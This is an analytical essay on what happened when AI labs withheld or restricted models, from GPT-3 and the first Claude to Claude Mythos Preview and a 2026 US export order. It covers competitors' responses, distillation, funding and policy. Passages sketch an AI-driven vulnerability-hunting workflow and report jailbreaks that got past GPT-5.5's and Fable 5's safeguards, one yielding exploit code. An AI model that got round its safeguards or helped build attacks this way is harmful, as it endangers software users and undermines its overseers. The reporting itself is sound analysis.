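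Cottier also estimated that published training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months, and a ready-made set of training text about four weeks. The GPT-3 paper did list OpenAI's training settings, which probably saved the volunteers two weeks of experiments. Hiding the code and data thus delayed the group by about three months, while the lack of processors prevented it from finishing. Sid Black, one of the project's leaders, put the chance that the group had the skill to build a full-size copy at only 40 to 50%, and Cottier thought even that was optimistic.

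OPT-175B, which Meta released to approved researchers in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was the first openly shared model as good as GPT-3. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, less than the estimated $12 million for GPT-3, largely because processors had improved. BLOOM followed two months later. A large international collaboration trained it on a French public supercomputer, with about €3 million of computing from French research agencies. Both teams said they were reacting to limits on access to models such as GPT-3.

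These are good examples of the substitution effect, since a company and a government both paid for alternatives and gave the restriction as a reason. But the alternatives were two years behind. Google and DeepMind had already built better models without them, and Cottier thinks the open copies did little to speed up the leading laboratories. OpenAI's restriction seems to have let more people eventually get a model like GPT-3 without speeding up the most capable developers.

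Cohere in Canada and AI21 copied the restriction. They trained comparable models and sold access through an API, with usage rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that in AI21's terms, the company's name often linked to OpenAI's charter, presumably because someone had used OpenAI's text as a template.

Withholding GPT-3 therefore gained far more time than withholding GPT-2. Shevlane attributes this to scale, since building GPT-3 took a lot of computing hardware and an engineering team that could use it efficiently. One OpenAI employee had expected the lead to last "a year, at best".

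### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, when no comparable chatbot was available to the public. In March 2023 it explained that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. Anthropic withheld this model almost silently, whereas it announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and then restricted it.

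In November 2023 *The Atlantic* reported that word of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot had nonetheless spread among OpenAI's staff in autumn 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told them to launch their own chatbot within weeks. That chatbot was ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022. Some people who follow AI safety have gone further and claimed that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, though one of them gave this only about a 30% chance of being right.

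It is more plausible that the rumour about Claude sped up ChatGPT's launch than that it showed OpenAI a chatbot was possible. OpenAI had already trained the model behind ChatGPT and had been working on a conversational version. The rumour could have made it hurry by weeks or perhaps months, which is still a real harm from a leak. But if Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, the rush that followed ChatGPT would probably have started then. Holding Claude back therefore seems to have delayed the rush, though by less than complete secrecy would have.

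OpenAI kept ChatGPT's weights private but let anyone use the chatbot for free. Within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared Google searches for the chatbot with searches for famous subjects such as Taylor Swift, and concluded that public attention to AI seemed much higher after the launch.

Competitors reacted quickly. In December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. In March the Chinese search company Baidu showed its chatbot, and Anthropic released Claude on the grounds that the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. These decisions have dates, and at least Google's had a reason recorded at the time, so they are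 much better evidence of acceleration than any reaction to GPT-2.

Google had been announcing chatbots and withholding them for nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in 2021, but it didn't let the public use either, citing safety. DeepMind did the same with Sparrow in September 2022. Competitors knew from these announcements that a fluent chatbot was possible, but none of the announcements started anything like the rush of 2023. ChatGPT may also have been better, and its public release proved that people wanted such a product. By withholding its chatbots, Google gave up a lead it might have had, without provoking its competitors much.

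### Sora and the customers it left waiting

OpenAI previewed Sora, a model that makes video from a written description, on February 15, 2024. The sample clips were longer and more realistic than anything on sale, but only testers and a selection of artists and film-makers could use the model until its public release on December 9. In October Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said the delay was partly to prevent misuse such as impersonation, but also to improve the model and find enough computing power.

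Competitors introduced their own video models before Sora's public release. Shengshu, a start-up in Beijing, showed a model called Vidu in April. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou released Kling in China in June and worldwide in July. Meanwhile, Luma and Runway released new models in the United States. Tencent published the weights of its video model on December 3, six days before Sora's public release. Kuaishou said Kling was earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year by March 2025.

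Sora may have served as an existence proof for at least one of these projects. OpenAI published no code, but it said that Sora combined two known techniques, one that turns noise into images step by step and the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Zhu Jun, Shengshu's chief scientist, said that this closely matched his team's existing approach and made them more determined to pursue it. His team had published a similar design in 2022. Zhu was promoting a product and had a reason to stress that it wasn't an imitation, but the response he described is what Choi's model would predict for a firm with a half-tested method.

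The American and Chinese companies had been building video models before February, so OpenAI's preview can't explain all of what they released by June. The preview's more distinctive effect was commercial, because OpenAI spent ten months advertising a product that nobody could buy while others had something reasonably close to sell. OpenAI could have avoided this by staying silent until December, or by launching earlier if it had the computing power.

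### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI placed a narrower restriction on its o1 model, which it released in preview on September 12, 2024. Customers could use the model but saw only a summary of its reasoning. The model works through a problem at length before answering, and it solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said competitive advantage was one of several factors it weighed in deciding to withhold the full reasoning. It also warned some customers who tried to extract the full text that they could lose access.

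The reasoning text is valuable because it makes distillation easy. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained s1, a strong reasoning model, on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model that showed its reasoning. The computing cost less than $50. If o1 had displayed its full reasoning, competitors could have collected thousands of such examples in days.

DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model 69 days after o1 and released R1 130 days after o1, on January 20, 2025. On one difficult mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8% and the finished version of o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method, and let users read the model's reasoning in full.

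DeepSeek's method didn't need o1's reasoning. DeepSeek gave its existing model problems with checkable answers, had it try each one many times, and adjusted the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. With this training alone, and no worked examples, the share of problems the model solved on the same mathematics exam rose from about 16% to 71%. The model also began to write longer solutions and check its own steps.

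OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model probably contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 did reveal the direction of its research, with charts showing that results improved steadily with more of this kind of training and more time to think. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with showing that longer reasoning improves results. But DeepSeek had published the training algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematics. News agencies had also reported on OpenAI's reasoning project in November 2023 and July 2024. DeepSeek was therefore already working on the problem, and o1 probably made it more confident in the approach and quicker to commit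 its scarce processors. Nobody outside the company knows how much sooner R1 came as a result.

Hiding the reasoning seems to have delayed distillation, the cheaper route, by about four months and to have done little against a laboratory that could do the training itself. After January 2025 anyone could distil from R1, and DeepSeek published six smaller models trained this way. In February OpenAI began showing users a more detailed account of its models' reasoning, though still not the original text.

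## The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, published a report of more than 200 pages about it, and said that most of its customers would not have access. Four years earlier, the company had quietly held back its first chatbot.

Anthropic limited the release because of the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and were meant to repair their systems before criminals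 got a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which the price would be $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent and $125 per million that the model wrote.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. At that rate, the $100 million of free use would pay for about 5,000 such searches.

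Anthropic couldn't quite have stayed silent or released the model openly instead. Axios and other outlets had already reported on the model's abilities before the announcement. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous skills, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the restriction, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

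### What the announcement gave away

Anthropic disclosed a great deal about what Mythos Preview could do but very little about how it had made the model. The system card has scores on more than a dozen standard tests and long accounts of the model's misbehaviour. The technical post by Carlini and colleagues reports that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

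The post also explains how the team searched for flaws, in enough detail that a competitor with a good enough model could copy the procedure at once. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Then they gave each of many copies of the model a different file, starting with the highest-rated, so that the copies wouldn't all find the same bug. Another copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

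Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it had the document in April.

Anthropic disclosed even less about training. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes its statement that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it couldn't give public proof because the details were "research-sensitive". Outsiders could still estimate the size of the gains. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses a combined index of test scores from the system card and finds a rise of about 8 points in the two months after Opus 4.6, which would previously have taken about six months. A calculation that thezvi cites suggests that the jump is unusual compared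 with Anthropic's earlier models but not with progress across the industry. Competitors therefore learned that Anthropic had found something useful, but not what it was. James Ellis's colleagues at GCHQ were in a similar position in 1970 and took three years to find the method.

The announcement also gave competitors little reason to change direction. Carlini and colleagues report that the model's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements, which every leading laboratory was already pursuing. Proof that something is possible should affect rivals most when it involves something they have neglected.

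### OpenAI's match within weeks

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered vetted security workers a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Journalists took it as a reply to Mythos, as in Heise's *After Anthropic Mythos*. So did the independent programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. He added that he had missed the programme it belonged to when OpenAI started it in February. That earlier start suggests that OpenAI had prepared most of its reply before Mythos was announced.

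| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Released Opus 4.6 | Started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security workers |
| February 24 | Gave its staff an early Mythos Preview | |
| March | | Had reportedly finished the first and longest stage of training a model codenamed Spud |
| April 7 | Announced Mythos Preview | Was finalising a similar model, according to an Axios source |
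| April 14 | | Offered GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| April 23 | | Released Spud to the public as GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI's February post *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that several developers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some with open weights. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber by adjusting a model it already sold to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse programs without their source code. A week is long enough to hurry such a launch, but OpenAI already had the underlying model and the vetting programme.

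GPT-5.5 was a more serious match for Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On April 30 the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10. On AISI's hardest isolated tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and OpenAI's previous model 52.4%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Neither difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is strong evidence that one is better. For example, a model with a true success rate of 30% would finish the simulated attack two or fewer times in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

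Graham told Axios on April 7 that other companies would need six to 18 months to release comparable models. The same article also reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, so there was reason to doubt his forecast even then. By early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

The speed of the match is evidence against copying. OpenAI couldn't study Mythos Preview's weights, and sixteen days is far too short to train a frontier model. In March, Sam Altman told his staff to expect a "very strong model" within a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. GPT-5.5 came out about when he had said it would, so OpenAI seems to have kept to a plan it made before the restriction.

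OpenAI may have heard about Mythos earlier, as it heard about the first Claude in 2022. But Anthropic's staff began using the model widely only on February 24, when OpenAI was probably well into the training stage it finished in March. A rumour could have persuaded OpenAI to test its model's hacking skills sooner or say more about them, but it could hardly have caused OpenAI to develop GPT-5.5.

How closely GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview depends on the version of Mythos. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), testers had used two versions, an early one that was very close to GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that the Glasswing partners received in April. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts,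 which no other model had managed, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If the two models were equally good at the network attack, Mythos would still get a lead that large by chance about 18% of the time, so the industrial result and Epoch AI's broader comparison are more informative than the network result.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the industry's trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. By that estimate, ordinary progress would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November, seven months after the announcement and within Graham's range. OpenAI had matched the version that outsiders first tested but was a few months behind the version Anthropic gave its partners.

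By Green and Long's test, Anthropic therefore gave away little by announcing the model, since its main competitor was only a few months behind.

### Talk and money in China

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, though many Chinese programmers use it anyway. The restriction therefore didn't take any official access away from Chinese customers, but the announcement still got a lot of attention in China. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translates Chinese commentary from April, describes the mood as grudging respect and reports that few observers doubted Anthropic's account of what the model could do.

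A writer for Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, compared the limited release to collecting protection money, imagining Anthropic's Dario Amodei telling companies that evil actors would soon have such tools and that Mythos would protect anyone who paid. The writer argued that if leading companies stopped selling their best models, followers could no longer train on them or even find out how the models solved problems. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC worried that foreign companies would repair their software first while Chinese companies had to find the flaws themselves.

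IDC's worry is partly right, because the partners learn of flaws earlier and can search their private code for more, while Chinese companies would have to search their own with weaker tools. But repairs to open-source software are public, so Chinese users can install them too, and Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it.

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's delegates for access to Mythos, and they refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a *New York Times* report that the exchange alarmed the White House, and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The request shows that someone in China wanted the model, but asking took little effort and doesn't show that any Chinese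 developer changed its plans.

DeepSeek did change its plans. Until the spring of 2026 it had relied on the personal wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and had never taken outside money. Then it raised $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa, reporters at The Information, that the Mythos preview had prompted him to raise the money. This is the best evidence for the strong claim from the episode, because it includes a date, a sum of money and a reason that people close to the decision gave at the time.

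The Information's report does not show that the restriction sped DeepSeek up. Its sources are anonymous, and Liang had other reasons to want money. Training costs were rising, and two of his Chinese competitors, Z.ai and MiniMax, had sold shares in Hong Kong in January. More importantly, the sources attributed his decision to the model's power, not to the limits on who could use it. Liang would have learned as much about its strength if Anthropic had sold it to everyone. The restriction itself might matter for the reason Founder Park gives, that a follower expecting to lose access to the model it learns from has to pay for more research of its own, but nobody has reported that Liang reasoned this way.

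Liang said in 2024 that chips were the problem, so DeepSeek may not have lacked money. At an assumed $27,000 each, $7.4 billion would buy about 270,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors, but Beijing was considering approving fewer than 200,000 for all Chinese companies. The money can still pay for Chinese processors, rented computers abroad and higher salaries, so it probably helps. DeepSeek reportedly raised another $15 billion in October (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). By then American restrictions had tightened and DeepSeek was preparing to sell shares, so the later sum is even weaker evidence about the effect of the April announcement.

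### When China would have caught up anyway

In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* took the forecast seriously. Tang has an incentive to impress his company's shareholders, but the forecast is also useful as a test, because a Chinese model that matched Mythos in December would come about eight months after the Mythos announcement.

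Whether a match in December 2026 would be early depends on the baseline. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in July. Counting from April 7, that lag put the match between August and November 2026, so December would be slightly late. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have reached its level in November. Counting from then, the match was due between March and June 2027, and December would be three to six months early. The first baseline treats Anthropic's leap as ordinary progress that rivals should match at the usual pace, and the second treats it as a lucky jump. Nobody can yet say which is correct, and the choice shifts the expected date by more than the announcement is likely to have done.

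Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and ChinaTalk noted that it came out with no visible government scrutiny. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, followed on October 23. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%. One good test score doesn't establish that K3.1 Pro equals Mythos Preview, but the progress in three months was very fast.

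Some of Anthropic's caution seems to have spread to Moonshot, a competitor that gives its models away, much as other companies adopted OpenAI's caution along with its methods after GPT-2. Moonshot deliberately gave up almost ten points, but it then published the weights on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

### Beijing's own restrictions

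The Chinese government responded to Mythos partly by considering restrictions of its own. In June and early July officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links this effort to concern about American models such as Mythos.

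The Commerce Ministry reportedly led the talks. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) explains that Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could use it, and wanted powers like Washington's. They also feared that if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos, foreigners without access to the American models could use it to attack China. But Chinese developers would lose customers they had won with cheap, good models if foreigners were cut off.

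The rules Beijing proposed on October 16 were milder than the talks had suggested. They would add 23 AI technologies, including large models and the software agents built on them, to a list of restricted exports. Companies would have to register before transferring a listed technology abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Within a week, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could license their models overseas.

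These talks are among the clearest policy changes that Mythos helped to cause, and they would slow the spread of capable models. A rival government responded to the news by thinking of its own laboratories' work as something to guard, whereas the race models mostly assume that a competitor will speed up or give up. Beijing was also reacting to the US government, which by July had already ordered limits on foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models.

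Chinese officials also resented being shut out. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarises an August Bloomberg report that the officials saw Mythos as a possible cyberweapon and were drafting ways to retaliate if Washington acted first. Anthropic has no business in China to punish, so retaliation would have been mainly symbolic.

### Who wanted it

The restriction made Mythos Preview well known among people who could pay for it. The US Treasury and other agencies asked to join the list of users, and the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff met Amodei on April 17, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). One of their concerns was that hackers with such tools could break into the financial system. The National Security Agency was already testing the model, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply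 chain risk after a dispute over the use of its AI. These officials were responding to a warning about their own security as much as to scarcity, so their interest doesn't show that restricting a model makes people want it more.

Some of the demand went to OpenAI. On April 21 it showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cybersecurity staff, and was also briefing allied governments, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic had given access to some 50 organisations. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave local water utilities as an example of the organisations its approach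 would serve.

This is the substitution effect, and customers moved to OpenAI quickly because it had a similar product to sell. But the money and attention went to a competitor that already had as much of both as almost anyone. The White House soon supported the restriction, urging Anthropic not to widen access.

Anthropic's sales are a poor measure of the restriction's advertising effect. Chinese commentators in April put its revenue at $30 billion a year, but nearly all of that came from models already on sale, and the Glasswing partners were using free credits. The full $100 million in credits would equal about a third of one per cent of that revenue.

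The model was both a competitor and a tool for security firms. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest, joined as launch partners. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (expert attempts to break into a client's systems) in under three weeks. An anonymous Chinese security researcher joked that half the people in the field should jump in a river. But there was soon more work to do, as Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May.

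### The charge of marketing

Some people without a competing product supported Altman's accusation of fear-based marketing. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and it had announced the world's most capable model without letting the public check it. One Chinese technology writer remarked that Anthropic could easily have launched Mythos in the usual way, with test scores, but chose to present it as too strong to release. The Decoder mentions another suspicion, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve a large model to everyone. Anthropic's existing service had a major outage on the day of the announcement.

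Some of the technical evidence also pointed to exaggeration. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, and that both scores were close to the earlier trend. For the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview turned up one minor flaw and four false alarms. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised.

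Epoch AI responds that CyberGym couldn't show a large lead because scores were already close to the maximum possible, as some of its questions are too vague for any model to answer. On newer and harder tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead. It also argues that the curl result and AISLE's claim concern finding flaws, which earlier models already did well, while Mythos Preview's big improvement was in turning flaws into working attacks. Recognising a flaw that somebody has pointed out, it adds, is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Epoch AI concedes that the rise in reported flaws may be due as much to companies' sudden spending on the search as to the model.

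Other independent judgements favoured Anthropic. AISI is a government body with nothing to sell, and its tests confirmed the jump, though only against networks without active defenders. Willison, the programmer who also called GPT-5.4-Cyber a reply to Mythos, defended the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), published the day Anthropic announced it.

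The danger can be real even if the company welcomed the publicity. Motive still matters for judging what the announcement achieved, since in Ding's model the prospect of a reward makes a warning weaker evidence that anyone is safer. But if the company restricted the model because it lacked the compute to serve everyone, the case against the restriction is also weaker, because a general release wasn't possible and customers would have had to wait anyway.

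### A model that outsiders can't copy

The restriction could have slowed competitors mainly by denying them Mythos Preview's answers for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Distillation was the subject of several disputes in 2026. Amodei accused Alibaba's Qwen team of training on Claude's answers. After Kimi K3 appeared, American officials accused Moonshot of the same, and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

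China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation against Moonshot. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said Washington had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. But a short interval doesn't prove independent work, because distillation is quick and Moonshot had more than five months after the release of Opus 4.6 to collect answers from that model. The timing argument works for OpenAI because there is evidence that it finished the main training before the announcement, but no such evidence is public for Kimi K3.

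People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. If the official is right, keeping the best models private should slow Chinese developers a great deal. However, the official works for a government that is seeking to justify controls, and the other two may want to protect the developers' reputation.

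Withholding Mythos Preview protected only its advantage over publicly available models. Sixteen days after its limited release, on April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, which gave competitors another strong model to learn from. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse dangerous requests, but within six hours AISI's testers found a method that bypassed its safeguards on every harmful hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

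If hacking skill follows from general ability in coding and reasoning, as both Anthropic and AISI believe, a competitor can gain some of it without hacking examples, by training its own model on ordinary programming answers from any strong public model. To prevent this, all the leading companies would have to withhold their general models, which would cost them most of their revenue.

Anthropic did protect the few months' lead that the stronger April version of Mythos Preview had over GPT-5.5. Competitors could learn from published scores that this extra ability existed, but they couldn't collect the thousands of worked attacks that would have helped them train for it. This protection weakens as more people get access. In October Anthropic replaced its fixed list of partners with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, so the protection now depends more on how well the company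 checks applicants and monitors their use of the answers.

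## The June 2026 export order and the autumn delays

In April Anthropic decided for itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but in June the US government restricted access to a newer model. Anthropic had released two versions of it on June 9. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to trusted security partners. On June 12 Anthropic received a government order to keep both from every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

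Before the June 2026 order, the United States had used export controls on AI chips but never on access to an AI model. The order also took away something customers were already using, and older evidence on embargoes suggests this kind of restriction is most likely to backfire. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers had come to depend on it.

### Why the government acted and then relented

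Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then pointed out several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

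Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws minor and already known. The company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order didn't stop foreigners from getting anything through this jailbreak that they couldn't already get elsewhere. The government could still reasonably fear that the next jailbreak would release more, and Anthropic concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible.

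The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately. It is unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model on American computers is receiving an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the law already covered it. According to the Harvard Law Review, the government may argue that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology, but the existing rules don't favour this reading.

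On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. The controls lasted 18 days, too short to have much direct effect on anyone's training. If they sped rivals up, they did so by changing the decisions of customers, investors and governments.

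### Products that already existed

The Beijing developer Z.ai offered its new model GLM-5.2 to subscribers on June 13, the day after the order, and published the weights on June 16, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). A model with some 750 billion parameters takes far longer than a day to train, and Z.ai had already released two of similar size, so the order could have moved the launch by a few days at most. The order did change how Z.ai advertised the model. The company declared that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time", according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026).

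Later that month, the Tokyo start-up Sakana released Fugu, which uses a small model to assign each part of a task to one of several outside models. A spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental", though the company's website promised advanced capability "without the risk of export controls", as The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026) reports. Because Fugu relies on other companies' models, it protects customers against losing any one of them but can't replace them all.

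In the same week, the Chinese security company 360 presented Tulongfeng, a tool for finding software flaws. The company said the tool had already found 3,432 flaws, including 105 that Chinese authorities had confirmed, so work on it almost certainly began before the order. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, gave a different reason for building such tools. He compared the abilities that Anthropic had revealed in April to a nuclear weapon, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. The June order, like the April restriction, took no official access away from Chinese customers.

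### Investors' money for Z.ai

The order probably helped Z.ai raise money. Its shares, which trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, rose by as much as 48% on June 15 and closed about 33% higher. JPMorgan raised its target price from HK$950 to HK$1,400. On July 9 the company agreed to sell up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, for HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion). That was more than six times the amount it raised when it listed in January, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). The company planned to spend the money on research, computing, acquisitions and general expenses by the end of 2027.

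The Next Web put Z.ai's market value at about HK$489 billion after the 33% rise, which implies a price of about HK$825 a share before the rise. At that price, the same number of new shares would have brought in about HK$16 billion, HK$15 billion less than Z.ai sought. That difference is a rough estimate of how much the order could have been worth to Z.ai. The estimate is generous because it attributes the whole price increase to the order, including the effect of the launch of GLM-5.2.

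There is also good evidence that Z.ai would have raised money anyway. On June 2, before the order, Caixin Global (2026) reported a planned share issue that included 12 billion yuan for developing models. A six-month restriction on share sales, dating from the January listing, expired on July 8, the day before the sale. Other technology companies also sold shares in Hong Kong that week, and together with Z.ai's sale the total may have reached HK$68 billion, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion*. In its notice, Z.ai referred to "capturing favourable market windows" and didn't mention the order.

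Investors may also have overestimated demand. The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge* cites the bank Jefferies, which doubted that the order would bring Chinese developers meaningful revenue, since most companies buy AI through an API instead of running open models themselves. Z.ai could still gain, because it can spend investors' money on training even if few new customers follow.

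### Governments that want their own models

South Korea came closest to new public spending because of the order. Korean companies and agencies had only just joined Anthropic's partner programme when they lost access (Shin 2026, *US export controls on Mythos*). By July 2, science ministry officials saw the episode as proof that the country needed its own AI and were reviewing a much larger investment (Kim and Han 2026, *Government*). The government also regrouped its research funding priorities and cited the control on Anthropic's model, according to Korea Economic Daily's *South Korea Recasts Strategic Technology Priorities*.

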